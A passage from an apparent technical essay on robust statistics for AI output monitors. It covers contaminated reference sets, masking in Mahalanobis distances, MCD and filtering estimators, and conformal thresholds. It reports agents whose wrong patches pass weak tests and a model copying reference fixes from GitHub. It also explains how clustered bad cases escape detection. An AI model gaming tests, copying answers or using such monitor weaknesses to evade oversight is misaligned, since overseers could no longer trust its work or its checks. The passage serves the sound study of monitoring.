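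Other features of the SWE-Gym audit may raise its rate. Two authors checked 15 of the patches labeled wrong, and one agreed that 10 were wrong while the other agreed on 12. If those proportions held for all the patches labeled wrong, the rate would be about 17% to 21%. The audit also counted only distinct patches, which may raise the rate because correct patches are probably more likely to be identical.

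Tests that reject correct patches also raise the contamination rate, because they remove good cases from the reference set. Zhang and colleagues found such tests in 1,091 of the 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks they judged. They repaired or removed these tasks before measuring the 26.1%, so the original collection may be more contaminated.

Stronger agents also write wrong programs that pass their tests. Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 passing attempts by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks. An AI auditor looked for requirements that each attempt might violate and wrote new tests for them. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second AI model agreed that the task required the behaviour being tested. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing attempts were wrong. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of SWE-bench, and 43.5% on the newer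 DeepSWE.

Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from leading models on DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The two audits used different models and attempts, but most of the gap probably comes from how they judged the patches. In Rajan's comparison, 542 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two screening models both called 47 of them wrong, and a stricter review confirmed the 12. The contamination rate for leading agents on this benchmark could be close to 1% or above 40%, depending on how strictly reviewers judge a difference.

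### Copied solutions

Comparing behaviour cannot reveal that an agent copied a correct patch. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that a leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. The benchmark had 731 tasks, so the model copied at least 48% of its solutions. For a monitor of how the model solves tasks, all 351 are bad cases, even though the copied fixes are as correct as the originals.

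Some of the 114 lost successes may be due to chance, since an agent does not solve exactly the same tasks on every run, but chance probably explains only a small part of the loss. Dan and colleagues cite another team that blocked copying on the same benchmark. In that test, 186 of a model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes.

How often a model copies seems to vary widely. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs, or 5%. Blocking the network is an easy way to stop this kind of copying, but as Dan and colleagues note, a model can still recall a fix it saw in training. Some of the 237 successes that held up may therefore be recalled solutions.

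Comparing a patch's text with the reference fix can find exact copies, but it also flags short fixes that a model worked out for itself. When Rajan asked Sonnet 5.5 for wrong patches without showing it the reference fix, 28 of the 91 patches that passed the tests matched the reference fix. The model may have remembered these fixes, or they may have been the shortest patches that passed.

### Weak and strengthened tests

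Zhang, who was not part of the SWE-Gym audit, directly tested what happens when a model trains on weak tests. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, then trained two versions of a small coding model on 250 short Python exercises. The versions differed only in the tests that decided the model's reward. One used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang ran each version five times. On new exercises, the models trained with the original tests scored 0.2 percentage points lower than the others, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

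The programs that the weak tests accepted during training matter more for a reference set. About 15% of them (2,821 programs) failed the strengthened tests. Zhang classified all of these rewarded failures under written rules that a person had approved, and found that 47.57% were truly wrong code. This means about 7% of all accepted programs were truly wrong. That is close to Rajan's rate for SWE-smith, but the tasks and models are so different that this may be a coincidence.

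Many of the other failures came from faults in the strengthened tests. In one exercise, the expected answers came from a reference solution with a bug, so 48 of the 102 tests required wrong answers. Other tests used inputs that the exercise ruled out, or rejected correct programs that were too slow. The share of truly wrong code was 68.84% under Zhang's first set of rules and fell as later versions of the rules excluded more failures. When Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%.

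### Errors that return to the same tasks

Zhang also tested whether a check requiring little compute could predict which exercises would have the most errors. Before training, the model wrote 16 solutions to each exercise, and Zhang measured how many of the solutions that passed the weak tests failed the strengthened ones, as a share. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the failure rate among programs accepted during training. On the 77 exercises that the check identified as weakly tested, 45.9% of accepted programs failed the strengthened tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Thirteen exercises were among the 20 with the most failures in all five runs, and 18 exercises accounted for about half of all failures.

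Different models also tend to fail on the same exercises. The results of the check correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 between the three models, so mixing their outputs would not dilute the errors much.

These figures include failures caused by faulty strengthened tests, which recur on the same exercise. Such faults seem to be concentrated in the exercises with the most failures, since 81% of failures are truly wrong code when each exercise counts equally, but only 48% when each failure does. The truly wrong programs are therefore probably spread more evenly across exercises than the failures as a whole.

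Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern among leading agents. On DeepSWE, new tests that an AI model wrote before seeing any attempts rejected 12% of the passing attempts. Adding tests from detailed audits of up to three attempts per task raised this to 64%, so a problem found in one attempt often appeared in others at the same task. However, about half of the rejected attempts had passed their own detailed audit. Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to unclear instructions, so many of the shared problems may not be errors.

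Recurring errors make a sample less informative than an independent sample of the same size. If the 2,821 failures were independent, a 95% interval for the share of truly wrong code would run from about 46% to 49%. Zhang's interval, which accounts for similarity between failures on the same exercise, runs from 36.4% to 60.5%. About 66 independent failures would give an interval that wide.

The same thing happens when a builder checks a reference set by hand. Suppose again that all ten solutions to seven of the 100 tasks are bad and the rest are good. A builder who checks every solution to ten randomly chosen tasks has a 47% chance of finding no bad solutions. Checking one solution to each of the 100 tasks also takes 100 checks and finds all seven bad tasks.

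Recurring errors do not average out for the monitor. Suppose each bad case differs from the good cases by a distance d in the monitor's features, in a random direction. If 70 such differences are independent, their average has a length of about d/√70, or 0.12d. If the 70 cases instead form seven groups of ten, with each group sharing one direction, the length is about d/√7, or 0.38d. Collecting ten times as many solutions to the same tasks reduces the first length to 0.04d but leaves the second at 0.38d.

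The centre of the reference set moves by 7% of these distances, so the shift in this example is small either way. The groups themselves may matter more. For example, a monitor that compares new outputs with their nearest neighbours in the reference set could treat ten similar bad cases as an ordinary kind of work.

There would often be few good examples nearby to correct this impression. Zhang looked at groups of eight attempts at the same exercise in which the weak tests accepted some attempts and rejected others. On exercises where every accepted solution in the earlier check had failed the strengthened tests, only 14.9% of the groups contained a program that passed both sets of tests, compared with 98.8% on exercises with no such failures in the check.

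Deleting duplicate programs would not break up these groups. Of the 2,821 failures, 2,680 were distinct programs, and on the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 truly wrong programs were different. Different programs can still share the same wrong behaviour. They would probably be close together if the monitor's features reflect what a program does, but might be spread out if the features reflect its wording.

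## Estimating normal behaviour from mixed data

Bad cases that share a mistake can lie close together in a monitor's features, and such a cluster is harder to detect than the same number of scattered cases. A monitor based on Mahalanobis distance uses the mean of the reference set and its covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. A cluster of bad cases pulls the mean towards itself and increases the variance in its own direction. Because the monitor measures distance relative to the spread of the data, the extra variance makes the cluster look closer to the mean than it is, an effect statisticians call masking.

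### How a cluster hides itself

Suppose the builder rescales the features so that the good cases have a variance of 1 in every direction. The bad cases form one cluster with the same spread, and its centre is D units from the centre of the good cases. The mean of the mixed set then lies εD from the good centre and (1−ε)D from the bad one. Along the line between the two centres, the variance rises from 1 to 1 + ε(1−ε)D², by an identity that *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* also uses in its proofs. In all other directions it stays at 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the bad centre from the mean is therefore

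(1−ε)²D² / (1 + ε(1−ε)D²).

As D grows, the cluster's squared distance approaches (1−ε)/ε but never exceeds it. At ε = 7%, this limit is 13.3. A cluster ten units away gets a squared distance of 11.5 instead of 100, and one a hundred units away gets 13.3 instead of 10,000.

Whether 13.3 is enough to raise an alarm depends on the number of features. With 100 features, the squared distances of good cases follow a chi-squared distribution that averages 100 and exceeds 135.8 for 1% of them, so a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate uses that as its threshold. A typical bad case gets about 98 from ordinary variation in the other 99 directions, and needs another 37.5 from the direction of the cluster to reach the threshold. When ε exceeds about 2.6%, the limit (1−ε)/ε falls below 37.5, and the monitor misses most of the cluster, however far away it lies.

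| Contamination rate (ε) | Limit on the centre's squared distance | Detection rate for a very distant cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | almost 100% |
| 2% | 49 | 80% |
| 2.6% | 37.5 | 50% |
| 5% | 19 | 11% |
| 7% | 13.3 | 5% |
| 20% | 4 | 2% |

In the example with 1,000 accepted outputs, this monitor would flag about 4 of the 70 bad cases and 8 of the 930 good ones.

Masking gets worse with more features, because there is then more ordinary variation for a bad case to stand out from. With 10 features, the monitor misses half of a distant cluster of bad cases when they make up about 6.3% of the reference set. That rate falls to about 2.6% with 100 features and 0.5% with 4,096, a common number of activations in one layer of a language model. Masking also gets worse if the bad cases resemble one another more closely than the good ones do. Eight identical bad cases in a set of 1,000 can never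 have a squared distance above 124, so a monitor with 100 features would miss all of them.

These figures assume that the features follow a bell curve, that the reference set is large enough to make sampling noise negligible, and that the builder takes the threshold from a chi-squared table instead of from the reference scores. The most important assumption is that the bad cases form a single cluster. If the 70 bad cases instead each lie ten units away in an independent random direction, the extra variance is spread across all 100 directions. The variance in each direction then rises only from 1 to 1.07, and the monitor catches about 99% of the bad cases.

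Recurring errors fall between these extremes. Suppose the 70 bad cases form seven groups of ten, each in a direction at right angles to the others. Each group is 1% of the set and has its own limit of 99, so the monitor still detects it. Detection depends on the share of cases that depart in the same direction, and about 26 in 1,000 are enough to go undetected. Different mistakes might still share a direction, for example if they all leave the model less certain of its answer.

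Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, show masking in data from a Philips factory that made metal parts for television sets and took nine measurements of each of 677 parts. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances showed only a few isolated outliers, but a fit that resists outliers revealed a strongly deviating group, parts 491 to 565. If these 75 parts (11% of the total) formed a single cluster, the formula explains why the ordinary distances missed them. The cluster's position could add at most 8 to their squared distances, and ordinary variation in the other eight directions would add about 8 more, for a total of at most about 16, below the cutoff of 19.

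A distorted fit can also make good cases look abnormal, which statisticians call swamping. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) gives an example with 200 cases, 20 of them outliers. Ordinary regression missed several of the outliers and wrongly flagged many of the other cases.

### Medians and trimming

For a single feature, the median is a good replacement for the mean. If 7% of the cases are bad and all have very high values, they can shift the mean by any amount, but they shift the median by at most 0.094 standard deviations. Half of all the cases must lie below the median, so it moves up only to the point with 50/93, or 53.8%, of the good cases below it.

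When 7% of the data are bad cases, no method can guarantee an error below about 0.094 standard deviations in estimating the centre of a bell curve. Two bell curves with centres 0.19 standard deviations apart overlap so much that adding a suitable 7% of bad cases to each produces the same mixture. Even with unlimited data, nobody could tell which centre was right, and a guess halfway between them would be off by that 0.094. *Recent Advances* states more generally that, for data following a bell curve, the worst-case error in the mean is at least of order ε, the fraction of bad cases, whatever the number of features or examples.

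Taking the median of each feature separately works less well when there are many features, because the small errors add up. An error of 0.094 in each feature gives a total distance of 0.94 with 100 features and 6.0 with 4,096. In general, the error can be of order ε√d, where d is the number of features. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the cases, can be just as far off. John Tukey proposed a median that takes every direction into account and keeps the error at order ε, but the known exact methods for computing it are impractically slow when there are many features.

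Trimming, which removes the cases farthest from the centre, has a similar weakness. With 100 features, a typical good case lies about ten units from the centre because its small deviations on each feature add up. A tight cluster of bad cases ten units away is no farther out than the good cases, so trimming can't remove the cluster without also removing many good cases. Yet if the cluster makes up 7% of the set, it moves the mean by 0.7 units.

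Anderson and Phillips (2025) tested this arrangement with 500 features in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*. The feature-by-feature median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all did considerably worse than newer methods, even with large data sets. With a lot of contamination, they seemed to do worse than the ordinary mean.

If the builder instead trims the cases with the largest Mahalanobis distances, most of the cases removed will be good. The cluster distorts the fit used to compute the distances, so its own distances look small, an effect called masking.

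### The minimum covariance determinant

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) method selects a compact majority of the data: the h cases out of n whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which measures the volume the cases occupy. It then uses the mean and covariance of those h cases, enlarging the covariance to make up for the omitted outer cases. Including a distant cluster would greatly increase the volume, so the method leaves it out if h is small enough.

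Trying every subset is impossible, because there are more than 10²⁴² ways to choose 750 cases from 1,000. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) describes the usual shortcut. The algorithm fits a mean and covariance matrix to a small random sample and measures the distance of all n cases from this fit. It then refits the mean and covariance matrix to the h closest cases, ranks all n cases again by distance, and repeats. The determinant of the covariance matrix never rises from one round to the next, and the algorithm stops after a finite number of rounds.

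The algorithm may stop at a subset that is not the best one, so it tries many starting samples. It runs two rounds from each, then continues with the ten most promising. With 100 features, a starting sample has 101 cases. If 70 of the 1,000 cases are bad, only about one such sample in 2,300 contains no bad cases. A start with a few bad cases can still lead to a good subset, but random starts become less reliable as features are added. A newer version avoids the problem by starting from six fixed estimates, each somewhat resistant to outliers.

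The MCD revealed the hidden group in the Philips data and a change after the first 100 parts. The company's engineers were able to explain both. In a data set of 59 Italian wines with 13 measurements each, ordinary distances flagged none, while the MCD clearly separated seven from the rest.

The MCD's breakdown point is roughly (n−h)/n, the share of cases it leaves out. With h = 750 and n = 1,000 this is 25%, so bad cases cannot push the estimate arbitrarily far if they make up less than a quarter of the set. Hubert and colleagues recommended this setting in their 2008 review as robust enough for most purposes. It would cover 7% contamination, but not the 26.1% that auditors found among SWE-Gym's passing patches or the 38% that people found among one small model's correct math answers.

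Choosing a smaller h raises the breakdown point, up to a ceiling of 50%. The ceiling applies to every method whose results adjust consistently when someone rescales or rotates the features. If more than half of the cases are bad, they could themselves form the compact majority. With a limited number of examples the ceiling is lower, because some of the h cases are needed just to determine the shape of the fit. The exact formula for the MCD, for data without special structure, is

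min(n−h+1, h−p) / n,

where p is the number of features. With 1,000 examples and 100 features, the best choice is h = 550, which gives 45%. With 400 features, the best possible value is 30%.

*The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator* (Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues, 2017) shows how sharply error increases when contamination exceeds the breakdown point. The simulations used 800 cases with 100 features and a variant of the MCD that behaves much like the original on data of this shape. With 20% contamination, the covariance estimate had an average squared error of 0.0019 when the method kept 75% of the cases. With 40% contamination, the error was 1.86 when the method kept 75% of the cases, but only 0.0032 when it kept half.

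Keeping fewer cases also makes the estimate noisier. Hubert and colleagues report that, with ten features and h set to half the sample, the basic MCD has an efficiency of 20.5%, meaning that it estimates variances about as precisely as an ordinary fit to a fifth of the data. A final step refits to every case that is not too far from the first fit, which raises the efficiency to 82% without lowering the breakdown point.

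The number of bad cases also limits how well such methods resist deliberate masking. *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data* (2026) considers someone who replaces good cases to hide existing outliers. With a method of this kind, which fits the best h of n cases, sufficiently extreme outliers stay visible as long as the old and new outliers together number fewer than n−h.

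The main obstacle for a monitor that reads activations is the number of features. The MCD requires each subset to contain more examples than there are features, since otherwise the determinant of its covariance matrix is zero. Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five examples per feature to avoid excessive noise. A set of 1,000 examples could support fewer than 200 features, while 4,096 activations would require more than 20,000 examples.

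### Filtering out excess variance

Filtering does not need to remove every bad case. Bad cases in random directions barely move the mean because they mostly cancel out. They can move it far only if many of them lie in the same direction, which also increases the variance in that direction. If a share ε of the cases shifts the mean by δ, those cases lie on average δ/ε from the centre of the good cases and add about δ²/ε to the variance. The 7% cluster ten units away shifts the mean by 0.7 and raises the variance from 1 to about 7.5. This increase in variance hid the cluster from the ordinary monitor, but the filter can use it to find the direction in which the cluster lies.

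Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, set out the basic algorithm:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining cases.
2. Find the direction in which these cases vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to what good cases alone would produce, return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, project all the cases onto that direction, remove those that lie farther out than good cases should, and return to step 1.

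In the example, the good cases would lie within about three units of zero along this direction and the bad ones around ten, so the filter could separate them almost perfectly. When the groups overlap, the filter also discards some good cases. The proof that the filter works requires only that it remove more bad cases than good ones.

A direct implementation of the theory was too cautious and removed no outliers in many realistic tests. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore adjusted the cutoff until the filter discarded between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected share of bad cases. They tested the adjusted filter on simulated data with 10% contamination and 100 to 400 features. Its error nearly matched that of the mean of the good cases alone, while the error of most other methods grew with the number of features.

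The guarantees depend on what the builder can assume about the good cases. If the builder knows their spread, and extreme values are no more common than under a bell curve, the error in the estimated mean is of order ε√log(1/ε). If the builder knows only that their variance is limited, the error is of order √ε. At ε = 7% these expressions equal about 0.11 and 0.26, though the theorems include constant factors that could make the actual bounds much larger. Neither grows with the number of features, whereas the feature-by-feature median's ε√d equals 0.7 with 100 features and 4.5 with 4,096.

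*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that achieves error of order ε, the smallest order possible, in time nearly proportional to the size of the data. The result holds when the contamination rate ε is small, the bad cases are mixed in at random, and the good cases follow a bell curve with nearly known covariance. There is evidence that no efficient algorithm can achieve error below order ε√log(1/ε) if an adversary can also delete good cases.

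### How many examples the guarantees require

Even without bad cases, the mean of n examples with d features has a sampling error of about √(d/n). To reduce this error to ε, a builder needs about d/ε² examples. At ε = 7%, that is about 20,000 examples for 100 features and 836,000 for 4,096, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

A monitor can work with a less accurate estimate of the centre. With 1,000 examples and 100 features, the sampling error is about 0.32, which adds only 0.1 on average to squared distances of around 100. The guaranteed accuracy requires 836,000 examples, but a useful estimate may need far fewer.

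The covariance is a bigger problem. The basic filter assumes the builder already knows the covariance of the good cases, but a Mahalanobis monitor has to estimate it from the same contaminated set. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give a filter for the covariance, which looks for excess variance in the squares and products of features. It needs on the order of d²/ε² examples, or about 2 million for 100 features and 3.4 billion for 4,096. They tested it on up to 100 features, with 20,000 examples and 5% contamination. Its estimate was almost exactly as accurate as one made from the good cases alone, but memory limits prevented larger tests.

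A better algorithm may not need many fewer examples. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) shows that any efficient algorithm in a broad class needs nearly d² examples to estimate the covariance within a factor of two. With unlimited computing time, about d examples would be enough. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) supports the same barrier for another powerful class of algorithms. These results don't rule out every algorithm, but they suggest that the need for extra examples comes from the problem itself and not just from the filter.

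A rougher estimate requires fewer examples. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) gives an efficient method that needs on the order of ε²d²/α⁴ examples, where α is the relative error allowed in the variance along any direction. With 4,096 features, ε = 7% and an allowed error of 50%, this comes to about 1.3 million examples, far fewer than 3.4 billion but still far more than 1,000.

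With too few examples, filtering can be worse than not filtering. Anderson and Phillips simulated 500 examples with 500 features, 10% of them bad. The ordinary mean had an error of 2.5, and the standard filter had an error of 13.5. With so few examples, even clean data has a variance of about 4 in some direction by chance. The filter's variance limit was about 1.7, so it kept removing examples until very few were left.

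Anderson and Phillips replaced the limit with (1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)², which allows for this variation. The error fell to 1.07, about what the good cases alone would give. For 1,000 examples and 100 features, the corrected limit is 2.7. The 7% cluster raises the variance to about 7.5, so the filter would detect it if the builder knew the spread of the good cases.

The researchers also tested language-model activations, which are closer to what a monitor would use. They collected 400 sentences that used "field" for a piece of land and 400 that used it for an area of study. Four small language models turned each use of the word into 384 to 768 numbers. The researchers then mixed "study" examples into the "land" set, at contamination rates of up to 45%, and tried to recover the "land" set's original mean.

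Here the corrected filter failed badly, apparently because it depends too much on knowing the covariance. A related method scores each case on its deviations in all directions instead of one direction at a time, giving more weight to directions of high variance. It did almost as well as the mean of the clean data in all four models, but it needed an extra rule to stop after removing twice the expected number of bad cases. Without this rule, it often did worse than the ordinary mean.

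These results are encouraging for estimating the centre of a monitor, but they don't show that the monitor would detect bad cases, since the experiment measured only the error in the mean. The two meanings of "field" may also be easier to tell apart than sound and unsound work.

### Regularisation and dimension reduction

Most builders have neither millions of examples nor a known covariance, so they have to simplify the problem. Regularisation does this by blending the estimated covariance with a simpler target, such as one with no correlations between features. The Mahalanobis distance requires inverting the covariance, and the blend can be inverted even when there are more features than examples.

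Regularisation alone does not protect an estimate from bad cases. In the simulation with 20% contamination, Boudt and colleagues found an average squared error of 16.7 with a standard regularised estimate, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, and 0.0019 when they combined regularisation with the MCD. Their combined method uses the same cycle of fitting and ranking to look for the h cases whose regularised covariance matrix has the smallest determinant.

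The researchers applied the method to 39 petrol samples, each with 226 measurements of absorbed light. Six samples contained added ethanol. The researchers tried different values of h, the number of samples the fit must include, and found a sudden change at h = 34, when the fit first had to include one of the six. They therefore chose h = 33, and all six stood out clearly. In principle, someone building a monitor could estimate an unknown contamination rate in the same way, but only if the bad cases lie far enough from the good ones to cause a visible change.

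Rotating the features can change the combined method's results, so they depend on how the builder represents the data. The method also understates deviations in directions where good cases vary very little. By default, it limits the ratio between the largest and smallest variance to 50, after some rescaling. If the true ratio is 1,000, the method can treat the smallest variance as about 20 times larger than it is, which shrinks squared distances in that direction by the same factor.

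Directions along which the data vary little can be important for a monitor. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) compared distances computed from different groups of principal components, which are directions in the data ordered by how much the data vary along them. The components with little variance seemed to carry information critical for detecting anomalies, though that information may not be useful for ordinary classification.

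Dimension reduction usually discards the directions in which the data vary least. A builder with 1,000 examples might keep the 100 directions of greatest variance out of 4,096. This makes the MCD usable, and an ordinary fit then misses half of a distant cluster at 2.6% contamination rather than 0.5%. But if bad cases differ from good ones mainly in a discarded direction, no later step can recover the difference. A distant cluster of bad cases adds variance in the direction that separates it from the good ones, so the builder is more likely to keep that direction. A nearby cluster adds little variance, so the direction that separates it could easily be discarded.

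Methods for data with many features are still improving. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Covariance in High Dimensions* (2025) introduces a regularised covariance estimate that handles both entirely bad cases and isolated faulty values in otherwise good ones, and describes it as the first to do so for such data. Entirely bad cases are the main concern in a contaminated reference set.

### Surviving 50% contamination and detecting bad cases

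An estimate can be quite wrong even when contamination is below the estimator's breakdown point. The median of a single feature has a breakdown point of 50%. But distant bad cases on one side shift it by 0.09 standard deviations at a contamination rate of 7%, 0.46 at 26%, 0.97 at 40% and 2.1 at 49%.

Even with the exact mean and covariance of the good cases, a monitor can miss bad cases, because its detection rate depends on how far they are from the good ones. With 100 features, a 1% false alarm rate and bad cases in a single cluster, the detection rates are roughly as follows.

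| Distance of the bad cluster (D) | Fit to good cases only | Ordinary fit with 7% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 26% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 5% |

A robust method can at best move a monitor from the last column to the middle one, which helps a lot at a distance of ten but very little at three. Theoretical work on breakdown points concentrates on distant outliers because they do the most damage to an estimate. Boudt and colleagues, for example, placed their outliers 50 or 100 units from the centre. Bad cases close to the good ones hardly affect the estimate, so a filter can safely leave them in, but a monitor is also most likely to miss them.

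Robust methods also look for cases that differ from the majority, and such cases are not necessarily bad. Hubert and colleagues applied the MCD to measurements of more than 132,000 objects in the sky and found two groups that ordinary distances had not shown. Astronomers identified the majority as mainly stars and the minority as mainly galaxies. When Diakonikolas and colleagues added artificial noise to genetic data from Europeans, their filter removed most of the noise, but it also removed data from some real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey.

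A reference set could contain similar minorities. If 100 of the 930 good cases use a rare but sound method, an MCD fit to 750 cases may leave out both those 100 and the 70 bad cases. The monitor would then flag both groups, and a reviewer could not tell from the distances which was which.

At 50% contamination, the data may have no majority. In the earlier four-choice example, a model that could solve only 20% of the questions produced as many lucky guesses as sound answers. If these formed two equally compact clusters, a robust method could find both but could not identify which one was normal.

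## Setting the alarm threshold on contaminated data

The detection rates above used a threshold from a chi-squared table. That threshold is reliable only if the features of good cases follow a bell curve. Builders often set the threshold from the reference scores instead, but bad cases in the reference set can distort that threshold even if a robust fit keeps them from distorting the score.

### Ranking a new output against the reference set

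*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which introduces a software package, points out that most anomaly detectors output scores and leave users to choose a threshold by rule of thumb. Conformal calibration ties the threshold to a false alarm rate instead. The builder fits the score on one set of accepted outputs and then scores a separate set of n outputs, the reference set for the threshold. For each new output, the monitor counts how many reference scores are at least as high as the new one. If there are C of them, the conformal p-value is

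p = (1 + C) / (n + 1).

The monitor calculates p, the new output's rank from the top as a share of all the scores, which *Beyond Validity* (2026) calls a normalised upper-tail rank. It flags the output if p is at most the threshold α. With 1,000 reference cases and α = 1%, it flags a new output when no more than nine reference scores equal or exceed the output's own.

Suppose first that all 1,000 reference cases are good. Ignoring ties, a new good case is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it lands in the top ten and raises a false alarm is 10/1001. This holds for any score and any distribution of features. A poorly chosen score lowers the detection rate, but it can't raise the false alarm rate above α.

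The guarantee requires new good cases to come from the same source as the reference cases. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) tests what happens when this condition is violated, using simulated particle collisions. The reference collisions came from a different range of masses than the new ones, and the method flagged 8.7% of ordinary collisions at α = 5%. A larger reference set did not help. A monitor could have the same problem if its reference tasks are easier than the tasks it is used on.

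### A perfect score with a badly placed threshold

Now suppose that 70 of the 1,000 reference cases are bad and that every bad case scores higher than every good one, so the AUROC is 1. Suppose also that new bad cases resemble the old ones and that α is 1%.

A new bad case is equally likely to take any of the 71 places in a ranking with the 70 old bad cases. The monitor flags the new case only if it ranks in the top ten, so despite its perfect score, the monitor detects only 10/71 of bad cases, or about 14%. It never flags a good case, because at least 70 reference scores are always higher than a good case's score.

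The limit applies to other scores too. If new outputs contain the same mixture of good and bad cases as the reference set, then a new output is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and the monitor flags at most a share α of all new outputs. Therefore

(1−ε) × actual false alarm rate + ε × detection rate ≤ α.

The monitor's detection rate cannot exceed α/ε, even if it flags only bad cases. A perfect score comes close to this limit once ε exceeds α, and a worse score puts some of the flags on good cases instead.

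| Contamination rate (ε) | Detection rate at α = 1% | Detection rate at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 100% |
| 2% | 48% | 100% |
| 5% | 20% | 98% |
| 7% | 14% | 70% |
| 26% | 4% | 19% |
| 38% | 3% | 13% |

These rates assume a perfect score and 1,000 reference cases. The monitor misses about half of the bad cases when ε is twice α, so a threshold with α = 1% fails at a contamination rate of around 2%. A robust estimate of the centre might tolerate 25% or even 50% contamination, but it does not protect a threshold taken from the contaminated scores. More data does not help either. The detection rate is still 14% with 10,000 reference cases, 700 of them bad.

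Dubey, Guha and colleagues measured such losses in simulations in *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025, revised December 2026). Their method looks for unusual changes in records that people leave over time, such as customer reviews. At α = 5% and with a clean reference set, it detected 63% of the people whose records contained a planted change. When they added high-scoring anomalies to the reference set, the detection rate fell to 54% at 5% contamination, 41% at 10% and 23% at 20%. The last two figures are below the limits of 50% and 25% given by α/ε. The actual false alarm rate fell to 0.1% at 20% contamination.

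The problem would be hard to notice from the reference set alone, because the monitor flags about 1% of the reference cases, as the builder intended. Reviewers would see few false alarms among new outputs and might conclude that the monitor was working well.

The 14% depends on new bad cases resembling the old ones. A new kind of bad case always raises an alarm if it scores higher than all 70 old ones, but never does if it scores lower than them, even if it scores higher than every good case.

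Errors that recur on the same tasks make detection uneven. Suppose the 70 bad cases form seven groups of ten, one for each error, and each group has its own narrow range of scores. The monitor catches about 91% of new cases of the highest-scoring error and no cases of the other six errors. Its average detection rate is about 13%, close to the earlier figure, but an overseer who tested it only on the highest-scoring error would think it catches nearly all errors.

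### When contamination lowers or raises false alarms

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, derive a bound on the actual false alarm rate. Let the reference set contain n₀ good cases and n₁ bad ones, and let h be the average share of those bad cases that score above the threshold. Then

actual false alarm rate ≤ α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] × (h − α).

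The bound is below α whenever h is greater than α, that is, when bad cases exceed the threshold more often than the permitted false alarm rate. Contamination then makes the monitor flag too few outputs. Bashari and colleagues expect this in most applications, because a reasonably accurate detector gives bad cases higher scores. In the example with a perfect score, nine of the 70 bad cases lie strictly above the threshold, so h is about 13% and the bound is 0.1%, while the actual false alarm rate is zero.

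If the bad cases score lower than the good ones, the effect reverses. They enlarge the reference set without taking any of the top places, so the threshold falls and more good cases exceed it. When all 70 bad cases score below every good case, the monitor flags any output that would rank in the top ten among the 931 good scores, and the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.07%. In general, with a target rate of α and a bad fraction of ε, the false alarm rate rises to about α/(1−ε). For a 1% target, that is only 2% even if half of the reference set is bad.

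Some bad cases could plausibly get low scores, since a memorised solution might look more ordinary than one the model had to work out. The slight rise in false alarms would then be a minor problem, because a monitor that scores bad cases lower than good ones will miss them at any threshold.

The physics paper gives an example of the more common direction. With 5% contamination by high-scoring signals, the actual false alarm rate fell from the intended 5% to about 0.9%. The paper calls this a "modest, bounded power loss", where power means the detection rate. That description is reasonable when α and ε are both 5%, because the limit on the detection rate, α/ε, is then 100%. If the physicists lowered α to 1% and left the contamination unchanged, they could detect at most 20% of such signals.

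The paper also warns that the false alarm rate may exceed α if the data used to fit the score is contaminated. Bashari and colleagues tested this by contaminating the fitting data and the reference data at the same rate. The actual false alarm rate stayed below α, but the detectors became worse at separating good cases from bad ones as contamination rose.

### Removing the highest scores

One repair is to remove the highest reference scores before setting the threshold. This works if the contamination rate is known and the score ranks every bad case above every good one. Removing the top 70 scores then leaves the 930 good cases, and the monitor catches every bad case while falsely flagging about 1% of good ones. The builder could get almost the same threshold by leaving the reference set alone and raising α to 8%.

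Real scores don't separate good and bad cases perfectly, so blindly trimming the highest scores also removes good cases. Suppose the 70 highest scores belong to 42 bad cases and 28 good ones, and the next highest scores are all good. After trimming, the monitor flags new outputs that would rank in the top nine against the remaining 930. A new good case can reach that position by outscoring all but 36 of the original good cases (the 28 that were trimmed and eight that remain), so the false alarm rate is about 4% instead of the intended 1%. If all 70 trimmed cases were good, the rate would be 8.5%.

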